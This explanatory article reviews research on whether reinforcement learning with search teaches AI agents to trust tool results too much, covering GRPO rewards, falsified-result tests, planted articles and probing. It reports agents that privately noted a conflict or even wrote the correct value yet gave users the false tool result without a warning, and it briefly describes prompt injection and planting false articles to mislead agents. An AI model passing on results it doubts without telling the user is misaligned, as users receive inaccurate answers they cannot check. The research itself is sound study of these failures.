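# Does reinforcement learning with live search teach AI agents to trust whatever their tools return?

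## How search agents are trained by reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, when to search again and when to answer. Without a search engine, a language model can draw only on what it learned in its original training, which has gaps and goes out of date. Engineers first filled the gaps with a fixed procedure. Software looked up a few passages for the user's question and added them to the model's input, and the model wrote an answer from them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, contrast this single round of retrieval with an agent that can read the first results, judge them inadequate and write a better query.

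A tool result is any text that a tool sends back to the agent, such as a page of search results or the output of a program. Training shapes how much the agent trusts these results as well as how it searches.

Agents often learn to search by reinforcement learning. They can also learn by imitating good searches written by people, but such demonstrations are expensive to produce in bulk. Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training raises the probability of whatever the model wrote in the attempts that scored well. *ReSearch* (2025) describes one such method, which uses no demonstrations of reasoning. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which has become the usual starting point for research on the subject.

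### One rollout on a two-hop question

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one training question. Jin and colleagues print rollouts from a trained model, including one in which the agent is asked where the company that distributed the rapper XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the agent has to find the company first and then its location.

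The model first writes that it needs to find the distributor. It then writes a query about the single and its distributor between two markers that identify the text as a query. When the closing marker appears, software pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine, adds the returned passages to the running text and lets the model continue. The first search returns a passage about *Revenge*, a mixtape that Empire Distribution released on May 16, 2017. The model writes that the company is Empire Distribution and issues a second query for its location. The second passage describes a record label with headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York City and Atlanta. The model writes "San Francisco, California" between two answer markers, which ends the rollout. This matches the answer key, the stored correct answer, so the rollout scores 1.

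This chain has a small gap because the question was about a single, while the passage, as printed in the paper, was about a mixtape of the same name. The model treated the mixtape's distributor as the single's and did not search further. Its answer matched the reference answer, so it received the same score as a more careful rollout would have.

### Outcome reward and exact match

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the final answer matches the answer key. Search-R1 uses exact match, in which a program compares the text of the agent's answer with the key and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. It does not score the queries, passages or reasoning separately. Jin and colleagues chose this simple rule partly because the usual alternative, a second neural network that judges answers, requires more computation, and because large-scale training is sensitive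 to the form of such a reward.

Exact-match grading can give a defensible answer a score of 0. A trained agent was asked for the title of the debut album by the band Weezer. It retrieved a passage describing a self-titled album, "often referred to as" *The Blue Album*, and answered "Weezer". The answer scored 0 because the key was "The Blue Album". The paper lists this case among failures in which irrelevant passages can mislead the agent, but the passage was relevant, and the problem seems to lie more in the grading.

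Abstention, declining to answer because the evidence is missing or too weak, also scores 0, since no answer key reads "I don't know". In another of the printed rollouts, the agent was asked which award the expansion of a 2008 magazine article, "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?", had been a finalist for. Its searches kept returning passages about the article itself, none of which (as printed) mentioned an award, and it answered "National Magazine Award". The key was "Pulitzer Prize", so the guess scored 0, as an abstention would have. Under this rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, compared with 0 for an abstention. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) state the general result that where every training question has an answer, any guess with some chance of matching the key scores better on average than abstaining.

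### How GRPO turns scores into learning

A score by itself does not say how to change the model. A 1 on a question that the model nearly always gets right is hardly news, while a 1 on a question it nearly always gets wrong points to something worth repeating. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, handles this by comparing several rollouts on the same question. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

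$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the text of a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and the text of a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. Two further terms keep each update small and hold the model near its starting point.

Suppose the agent attempts the "Revenge" question eight times. Two rollouts correctly answer San Francisco, four name a wrong city and two abstain. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73. The four wrong answers and the two abstentions all have the same advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

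With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If one of the two successful attempts took the same steps as the printed rollout, its first query, its second query and the sentence in which the model moved from the mixtape to the single all receive +1.73. The calculation doesn't distinguish the steps that led to the answer from those that contributed nothing.

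The same arithmetic for other splits of eight rollouts gives the following.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if not | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none incorrect | 0 |

The model learns nothing from the groups in the top and bottom rows. All eight rewards in each group are equal, so each equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, but in practice the advantage is treated as zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question equals the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between two directions of change, one that favors the correct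 rollouts and one that favors the incorrect ones. This multiplier is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all of them are correct or all are incorrect.

Such groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the probability that all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is under 1% when $p$ is one half and about 66% when $p$ is 5%. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. A later variant of the method, *DAPO* (2025), discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions on which the rollouts disagree. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that this wastes the computing time spent on the discarded rollouts.

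If the search engine returns a plausible but false result and all eight rollouts repeat it, all eight score 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. Training can reinforce doubt only if, on the same question, at least one rollout doubted the passage and scored higher for it. Yang and colleagues work out a separate side effect that dividing by the standard deviation has on rewards meant to encourage abstention.

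### The Search-R1 recipe

Search-R1 keeps the training environment fixed. The agent searches a copy of English Wikipedia from December 20, 2018, which *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. For every query, a retriever called E5, which matches queries to passages by meaning rather than by shared words, returns the top three passages. The agent can take at most four actions, so it can search at most four times. Training questions come from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models are from the open Qwen2.5 family and have 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A training run takes 500 steps on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

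Search-R1 by default uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction, whereas GRPO compares it with the average for a group of rollouts, five per question in Search-R1. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, and which algorithm scored higher depended on the model. Across seven test sets, the plain 7-billion-parameter model's average share of exact matches was 0.431 with PPO and 0.350 with GRPO, while the version already tuned to follow instructions averaged 0.385 with PPO and 0.396 with GRPO. Both algorithms use the same outcome reward, so the choice between them does not change what the agent is rewarded for.

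By that score, the training method works. The same 7-billion-parameter family scored lower without it, averaging 0.304 with a single fixed round of retrieval and 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine. Later research has continued to use the set-up. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) uses the Search-R1 prompt format to study what matters in training search agents, *Harness-1* (2026) includes a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model among its baselines, and Yang and colleagues adopt the corpus, the retriever and both limits.

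Nobody edits the corpus during training or plants anything in it. Much of the answer key also comes from the same source, Wikipedia. For Natural Questions, annotators marked the answers to real Google queries in Wikipedia articles, so a passage that plainly answers one of those questions will tend to match the key. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, reports an average recall of only about 0.30 for the best retriever it tested. The agent therefore gets plenty of practice with irrelevant passages, but much less with passages that answer the question incorrectly. When agents train on the live web, the text they search is no longer fixed or limited to the source of the answer key.

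### How training leaves out the retrieved text

Much of the text in a rollout is not written by the model. If training treated all of it alike, the +1.73 in the worked example would also apply to the encyclopedia's sentences about Empire Distribution, and the model would become more likely to produce those sentences. Jin and colleagues prevent this with a mask that marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from the search engine. The training loss counts only tokens marked 1, and the penalty for drifting away from the starting model also ignores retrieved tokens.

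The mask raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score across the seven test sets from 0.343 to 0.431, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 0.262 to 0.303.

The mask keeps the model from learning to recite passages, but the passages stay in the text that the model reads, and every later token depends on them. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a similar mask in supervised training, where later reasoning is conditioned on the masked text just as it would be without the mask. In the "Revenge" rollout, the model wrote the sentence naming Empire Distribution as the company directly after reading the passage. Because the model wrote that sentence, it carries the indicator 1 and receives the full advantage. Training therefore strengthens the step from "a passage states this" to "this is so", and the mask does not prevent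 that. A sentence of doubt would be reinforced in the same way if the rollout containing it scored better than the rollouts it was compared with.

### What the reward responds to

An agent can evidently learn from the outcome reward alone how useful a search tool is. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained one agent with a search engine that returned random passages, and it quickly learned to stop searching. Another agent, trained with an older keyword-matching engine, learned to search more often to make up for poor results. But searching never helped the agent given random passages, so it could learn to avoid the tool altogether without learning to tell true passages from false ones returned by the same engine.

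The same study also tested a reward for retrieval. Rollouts that ended in a wrong answer got partial credit if the retrieved passages contained the reference answer. This brought no consistent gain, and the average score of the 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO fell from 0.389 to 0.340. Even this reward only checked whether the passages contained the answer's text, so a worthless page that contained it would have earned as much credit as a reliable one.

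In some of the printed rollouts, the agent does seem to check its answer. Asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious, the Search-R1 agent found that Britney Spears was the singer and that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It then searched for McComb's location before answering. Jin and colleagues call this self-verification, but it is one example, and the extra search did not check whether Spears was born in McComb. It also used the same encyclopedia, and the rollout would have scored 1 without it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether or not its source was reliable, which leaves open what an agent trained on this reward learns about when to trust a source.

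## What counts as trusting a tool too much

Reliance is the degree to which an agent's answer depends on what its tools return. An agent that looks up today's exchange rate and reports the figure relies entirely on the search engine, and it should, because it has no other way of knowing. Reliance becomes a fault when it is out of proportion to the source's reliability. Credulity is trust in tool results that does not fall when the results become less reliable. Calibrated source skepticism is trust that rises and falls with the source's reliability. A credulous agent and a calibrated one behave alike when given a good encyclopedia, and differ only when a bad source replaces it.

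### Adoption and override

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let an agent call a tool, replaced the answer in the tool result with a false one, and checked whether the false answer reached the user. One of their two measures of reliance, the adoption rate, is the share of cases in which an agent that saw a false result repeated it. Yang and colleagues point out that a high adoption rate does not establish a fault, since tools exist to supply what the model does not know. If a user asks for last night's score and the search engine returns a plausible wrong one, the agent has no knowledge of its own to check it against.

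The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool. To identify these questions, the researchers asked each one three times with no tool and required at least two correct answers. All 14 models met this standard when asked which animal first orbited the Earth (Laika), yet several answered "Albert II" after receiving altered search results. The override rate is the sharper measure because it excludes questions the model could not answer on its own.

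Replacing a right answer with a tool's wrong one does not prove that an agent trusts the tool too much, because the agent cannot tell which of its answers are right. A model that gets a question right two times in three may do well to defer to a reference work that is right 19 times in 20, even though this will occasionally replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether the agent was wrong to defer depends on how sure it was and how reliable the source was.

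### A rule for two conflicting answers

Suppose an agent holds its own answer with probability $p$, and a source that is right with probability $r$ gives a different one. Exactly one of the two answers is correct, and the agent and the source err independently. The source's answer is correct if the agent is wrong and the source is right, which has probability $(1-p)r$. The agent's answer is correct if the agent is right and the source is wrong, which has probability $p(1-r)$. Since they disagree, nothing else can have happened, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of the source's answer as

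$$\frac{(1-p)r}{(1-p)r + p(1-r)}$$

This is above one half exactly when $r$ is greater than $p$. An ideal reasoner therefore adopts the source's answer only if the source's reliability is higher than the reasoner's own confidence.

| Agent's confidence $p$ | What disagrees with the agent | Probability of the other answer | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | One source with $r$ = 0.95 | 0.83 | Adopt |
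| 0.8 | One source with $r$ = 0.7 | 0.37 | Keep own answer |
| 0.8 | Three independent sources with $r$ = 0.7 | 0.76 | Adopt |
| 0.8 | Three copies of one source with $r$ = 0.7 | 0.37 | Keep own answer |

Odds make the effect of copies easier to follow. At $p$ = 0.8, the odds on the other answer start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A source with $r$ = 0.7 multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Three independent sources multiply them by 2.33 three times, which brings the odds to 3.18 and the probability to 0.76. Three copies of one source multiply them only once, because the copies would exist whether the original was right or wrong. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that language models prefer some kinds of source to others, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse the preference. An ideal reasoner would change its mind this way only if the repetitions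 were independent.

Real questions usually have more than two possible answers. Comparing $r$ and $p$ is still enough to choose between the agent's answer and the source's if the agent spreads its remaining doubt evenly over the alternatives and the source's errors are also spread evenly. The source's answer is then somewhat less probable than with only two possible answers, because the other candidates have some of the probability.

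Under this rule, even an ideal reasoner can have a high override rate. With $p$ = 0.8 and $r$ = 0.95, it adopts the source's answer whenever they disagree, including when the source is wrong. If a test showed it only false results that all appeared to come from a source with $r$ = 0.95, its override rate would be 100%. A credulous reasoner's override rate would stay high even as the signs of the source's reliability got worse.

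### How models weigh their own knowledge

Research on this conflict began with models that read a supplied document, called the context, before answering. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages, Olympic records and news. Each question came with a document containing the answer, and the researchers altered that answer in steps from slight to absurd. They measured two opposite errors. Context bias is following a wrong document when the model's own answer was right, and prior bias is keeping a wrong answer when the document was right. A test needs to measure both because a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test that used only false ones.

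GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of the cases where only its own answer was right, and kept its own answer in 4% of the cases where only the document was right. In 26% of the cases where only Llama-3's own answer was right, it gave an answer that matched neither. A test that counted every wrong answer as adopting the document's answer would have mistaken these for too much trust in the document.

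The models followed the document less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. Even in the subject where this effect was strongest, the rate fell by only 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in that probability. The models were also less likely to follow a document that gave an implausible value. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, while the correct figure was 30 mg. It accepted an altered document that gave 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

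Wu and colleagues then tried a simple correction. They put the model's confidence with and without the document on a common scale, then kept the answer with the higher confidence. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its context bias fell by about two-thirds, while its prior bias quadrupled from a low level. Doubting the documents more was worthwhile on this test, which contained far more false documents than a normal search would return.

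Other studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether models keep their own answers or follow a document that contradicts them. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models kept their own answers about 47% of the time, with a later study in which they followed the document about 96% of the time. The 2021 study swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that something was wrong, while the later one used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

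Jeripity Venkata placed one sentence containing a false answer before each of 450 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time. When the model answered first and then read that a new source disagreed, the figure fell to 85.1%. All five models tested resisted more on well-known facts when they had answered first, but when the false answer came first, it made little difference to four of them whether a fact was famous or obscure. The wording "new source disagrees" may explain part of the drop, since it tells the model there is a conflict. But a search agent often searches before it has stated an answer, which is closer to the condition where the models' own knowledge had the least effect.

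Whether a model trusts a source too much also depends on what it was told to do. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge but gave it a passage anyway. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier view, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. When told to answer only from the passage, the same model did worse if the passage contradicted its own view. The questions had more than one defensible answer, and the own-knowledge tasks were scored by agreement with the model's earlier view. The scores therefore measure whether the model used the source it was told to use, not whether its answers were true. For example, an agent asked to summarize a mistaken article should report the mistake as something the article says.

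### How models weigh the reliability of a source

The other quantity in the rule is $r$, the tool's accuracy. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a predictor's suggested answer, and stated the predictor's accuracy in the prompt. If the predictor chooses evenly among the wrong options when it errs, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the suggested option by $3r/(1-r)$. A predictor with 25% accuracy is guessing, so its suggestion should leave the odds unchanged, and a suggestion from a less accurate predictor should lower them.

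Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4 in the Qwen model and 1.5 in the Gemma model. Both models moved toward the suggested option even when the declared accuracy was zero. They moved away from an option when a professor told them it was wrong, so they could use evidence against an answer, but they did not infer such evidence from a low accuracy figure. In a further test, the researchers put the suggestion inside a mock web page with an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning weakened the effect but did not remove it. This behavior nearly meets the definition of credulity, though the models tested are far smaller than those behind commercial search agents.

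Larger models show a similar pattern with search results. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false results and told six models to take the labels into account. The average adoption rate was 74.9% with the label "High" and 70.3% with "Low". None of these results contained the right answer, so an agent that heeded a "Low" label had to rely on its own knowledge or decline to answer. Even so, a drop of under five points is small for a label that marks the source as unreliable.

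An agent could trust a tool too much because it misjudges sources or because it does not use the judgment it has. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these causes. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different figure, and measured how far each model moved its answer. They proposed three norms: a model should move more for a more reliable source, move more when the claim brings it closer to the truth, and not move at all if it was already right. Overall, movement had a correlation of about 0.03 with the site's reliability, as rated by outside experts, and 0.07 with its popularity, both close to zero.

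When the researchers had the models rate each site first, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the outside ratings, so the models could identify reliable sites fairly well. Their movements correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so much of the information in those ratings went unused. Newer and larger models did better on truth but no better on sources. The third norm is stricter than the rule above, since a model at $p$ = 0.8 has no way to confirm that its answer is right and should sometimes change it. The near-zero response to reliability is harder to excuse, because $r$ is half of the decision under the rule.

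### Faults that resemble credulity

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a page, for example telling the agent to forward the user's emails. Unlike a false claim, a hidden instruction is meant to make the agent do something rather than believe something. Even a page that is right about every fact has no authority to give the agent orders. An agent could judge claims perfectly, or doubt all of them, and still obey hidden instructions. Guo and colleagues cite injection as a separate line of security research, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. When they attributed a suggested answer to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", some of the models' written reasoning treated the suggestion as an instruction.

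An agent can search too often and still judge every result well, because deciding when to use a tool is separate from judging what it returns. In *The Web Tool Trap*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured both how often models searched on questions they could already answer and how often they took false web content into their answers. Across ten models the two rates rose together, from 24.8% and 28.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 52.9% and 67.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. The two faults may share a cause, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other.

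Search can do harm even when no result is false. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a mixture of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. A model that finds pages about presidential elections and names a president for 2075 has drawn a conclusion the pages don't support, even if they are all accurate.

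The model may also invent a false statement that no source contained. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compares answers given with no context, correct context and misleading context, which helps to distinguish invention from adoption. An error the model makes even without context is its own. If the error appears only with misleading context and repeats what that context states, the model has adopted it.

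### Hard cases

A model may have learned a firm answer in training about a fact that changes every week, such as the song at the top of a chart. That answer is almost certainly out of date, so $p$ should be close to zero and the model should prefer even a mediocre source. Yang and colleagues found that adoption rose from 59.7% on facts that never change to 76.6% on fast-changing ones, and most of that rise looks reasonable. The override rate barely moved, from 53.9% to 56.1%. An ideal reasoner would keep its own answer more often on permanent facts it knows than on facts that may have changed since training, but the nearly flat override rate gives little evidence that models do this.

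Calculators are normally so reliable that deferring to them is right. A model that gets nine calculations in ten right should accept a slightly wrong product from a calculator that has never failed before. But $r$ has to reflect the particular result as well as the tool's record. A positive number raised to any power cannot be negative, so a minus sign there brings $r$ to zero. In the same study, models adopted 56.3% of false results that kept the correct sign and 14.7% of those that reversed it, with override rates of 50.9% and 15.5%, so they evidently checked something. The 15.5% is clearer evidence of excessive trust than the 50.9%, because in many of those cases a glance at the problem would have exposed the error.

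An agent with no view of its own has no basis for overriding the tool. With two equally likely candidates, $p$ is 0.5 and the formula gives $r$, so the answer is exactly as trustworthy as its source. The agent can reasonably repeat that answer if it also conveys the uncertainty. At $r$ = 0.55, stating the answer as fact would mislead the user, so the agent should hedge or abstain.

Relying on a single authoritative source is not credulity either. A source with $r$ = 0.95 multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19, while three independent sources with $r$ = 0.7 that agree multiply them by 12.7. An agent that always required a second source would sometimes choose weaker evidence over stronger evidence. An agent that counted pages would do so often, because many pages copy one another.

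### The case for deference

Good documents can make a model much more accurate. In ClashEval, a correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1%, and on recent news from 8.8% to 97.1%. An agent that second-guessed such documents would lose much of this benefit. Deferring to tools may therefore usually be right, and teaching agents to doubt them could do more harm than good.

This is consistent with the formula, under which an agent should defer whenever $r$ exceeds $p$, but that does not mean it should defer to every source. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on its own, and nine in ten of its results come from sources with $r$ = 0.95 and the rest from a source with $r$ = 0.3. If it always defers, its accuracy rises to 88.5%. If it can recognize the bad source and keeps its own answer there, its accuracy rises to 93.5%. Always deferring therefore produces almost twice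 as many errors as deferring selectively.

The agent gains the extra accuracy only if it can tell the sources apart. If nothing distinguishes the bad source, the agent can only use the average reliability of 0.885, which is above 0.8, so it is right to defer every time. If all the sources had $r$ = 0.95, the credulous and calibrated agents would give identical answers and both score 95%.

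## How often agents repeat false results, and whether they notice

An agent that defers to its tools will sometimes repeat their mistakes. How often depends partly on whether it can recognize a bad result and partly on what it does next. Yang and colleagues, who defined the adoption and override rates, measured them for 14 models and three tools. The tools were a web search engine, a code executor that runs programs the agent writes, and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that does part of the work and reports back.

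### How the researchers falsified the results

In the search test, agents wrote their own queries to answer 418 factual questions. A real search engine returned the results, and another language model rewrote them to state a false answer the researchers had chosen in advance. Some of the false answers were plausible. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the results named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the office. Other false answers were taken from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the chancellor, or made up, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

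The rewriting also removed the right answer wherever it appeared, so an agent that searched again could not find it.

In the sub-agent test, agents had to summarize three named documents. They never saw the documents but could ask the sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The false summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, described the design as using convolution instead of attention. In a second version, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

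The code executor test used 300 single-operation arithmetic problems. The agent's program ran normally, but software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A second version used factors from about 2 to 101. Each problem had a fixed factor, so rerunning the same program gave the same wrong number.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption, plausible false result | Override, plausible false result | Adoption, second version |
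|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated answer) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (false claim added) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger error) |

These averages cover models with very different adoption rates. With plausible false search results, adoption ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, it ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. But Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the false search results.

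The GPT models solved between 85.2% and 93.6% of the arithmetic problems on their own, yet replaced a right answer with the tool's wrong one about half the time or more. Some of this deference is defensible, as it is when a person trusts a calculator. The models also resisted errors more when the errors were easy to see, adopting 13.0% of false sums but 57.1% of false logarithms. It is harder to defend accepting "11" as the name of the chancellor of Germany, however reliable the search engine is, and agents still adopted such answers in about one case in eight.

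Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 of the questions with four stronger models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5). Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3%, and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. The override rates are imprecise because each model attempted each question only once. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 33.3%, for example, has a 95% interval from 13.6% to 54.5%, though even the low end would mean replacing roughly one known answer in seven.

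Agents did worse on some harder tasks. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report in which researchers had altered one decisive sentence. The adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate was 91.9%. That override rate overstates the problem, because some of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky guesses, which an agent should give up when a report contradicts them. The models averaged only 40.3% without the report, and random guessing among four options would get at least two of three attempts right, enough to count as known, on 15.6% of questions. In another test, six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Falsifying both steps cut average accuracy from above 98% to 26.2% when the fact came from a sub-agent and to 19.8% when it came from search.

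### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Nearly every model called the code executor more often when it returned false output, which suggests that the models detected a problem. To look for doubt more directly, Yang and colleagues had another language model read the final reasoning of six models in runs where those models adopted a plausible false result. Two of the six, the reasoning versions of Qwen3, expose their full reasoning text.

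In the code executor runs, the smaller Qwen model mentioned a conflict with the tool's output 87.9% of the time and the larger one 96.0% of the time. They wrote the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of runs, respectively, but then answered with the false one. In the search runs, they mentioned a conflict about half the time or slightly more, and wrote the correct value in 17.6% and 28.5% of runs. Mentioning a conflict is weaker evidence than writing the correct value that a model noticed the false result, because some of the conflicts mentioned were only about rounding or formatting.

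The two GPT models mentioned a conflict in under 15% of cases. For GPT and Gemini, however, the researchers could read only the companies' summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out doubts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 27 of the 43 available search summaries, but none of the 43 answers warned the user.

Across the search and code executor tests, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted a false result included a warning that something might be wrong. Most of those warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in 53.3% of the search answers where it adopted a false result. Excluding Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%. The agents had room to add a warning in the search test, because the prompt required a short final line with the answer but allowed any amount of text before it.

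Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of doubt inside three open models using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded activations just after the code executor's first output and trained each probe to separate runs in which the model accepted a correct number from runs in which it accepted a false one. Given one run of each kind, the probes would tell which was which at least 99.3% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished false outputs from true ones, even when the model's final answer repeated the false number.

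The probe results do not establish that the models recognized the outputs as false, because a probe can use any difference between the two groups, even one that has no effect on the model's answer. For example, multiplying a number can change its sign, size and number of digits, and a probe could detect any of these. The probes also covered only arithmetic, so nothing comparable is known about false search results.

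In a further experiment, the researchers added the average difference between activations for false and correct outputs to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. If that difference represented doubt, adding it should make the model reject false numbers and answer correctly more often. A small amount did this in Qwen3-30B. Adoption fell from 58% to 45%, accuracy on the falsified problems rose from 23% to 29%, and accuracy with correct outputs stayed at 100%. Four times that amount cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct outputs fell to 10%.

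In Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, the same small amount of steering lowered adoption only from 28% to 25% and reduced accuracy from 17% to 7%. Steering in the opposite direction, which should have made the model more trusting, raised accuracy to as much as 36% and hardly changed adoption. The probes evidently found a real difference, but steering with it does not simply raise or lower the model's doubt.

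### Believing a false result and passing it on

An agent believes a false result if its own estimate of the answer moves to the false value. It passes the result on if it gives that value as its answer, regardless of its own estimate. The adoption rate counts both. A Qwen model that worked out the right number, wrote it down and then reported the tool's number was probably passing on a result it had reason to doubt. Belief is the more natural explanation for the agent that read that Olaf Scholz was chancellor and raised no objection, although written reasoning is an incomplete record of what determines an answer.

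The two faults would have different causes in training. If agents believe false results, training has shaped how they weigh evidence, or has failed to correct it, and they would need practice with sources of differing reliability. If they pass on results they doubt, their judgment of the evidence may be sound, but training has taught them that the expected answer is the one the tool returned. Practice at spotting falsehoods would then help little, because they already spot many. They would need a reason to act on their doubt by trusting their own answer, abstaining or warning the user, and an outcome reward gives no credit for a warning.

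Prompt instructions changed behavior only modestly. Telling models to compare search results with their prior knowledge lowered their adoption of plausible false answers from 75.4% to 67.6%, averaged over six models. It also lowered their average accuracy when the search results were correct, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Qwen3-30B became more skeptical of both good and bad results, and its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%.

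Telling agents to run a different search whenever they found a conflict lowered adoption of false search results to 70.0% without reducing accuracy. Checking would probably help more in ordinary use, because the extra search in this test could not find the right answer. With the code executor, a similar instruction lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4%. Telling agents to disclose conflicting evidence lowered search adoption only to 72.0%, but an agent could fully follow that instruction and still choose the false answer.

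### When the true evidence is still there

Yang and colleagues left the agents nothing true to find, whereas Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, added one false article to a collection that still contained the truth. They had a language model write four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, some reliable and some not. They asked about invented laws, companies and events, and dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. The agents' own knowledge was therefore almost useless, and they had to compare sources.

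One question was about the maximum fine per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave it as $2.5 million. In the adversarial condition, the first search also returned a planted article as the top result. It cited a made-up study and gave the fine as $8.7 million. If each article had an independent 70% chance of being right, four articles against one would make the odds 12.7 to 1 in favor of $2.5 million. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some attempts, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer.

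Across 587 questions with ten attempts each, the planted article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, o1's from 39.0% to 8.4% and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 searched about as much either way, averaging 6.45 tool calls without the article and 6.61 with it. The prompt had told every agent to be skeptical and compare sources. Shah and Ozgur's accuracy figures do not separate answers that repeated the planted claim from other mistakes.

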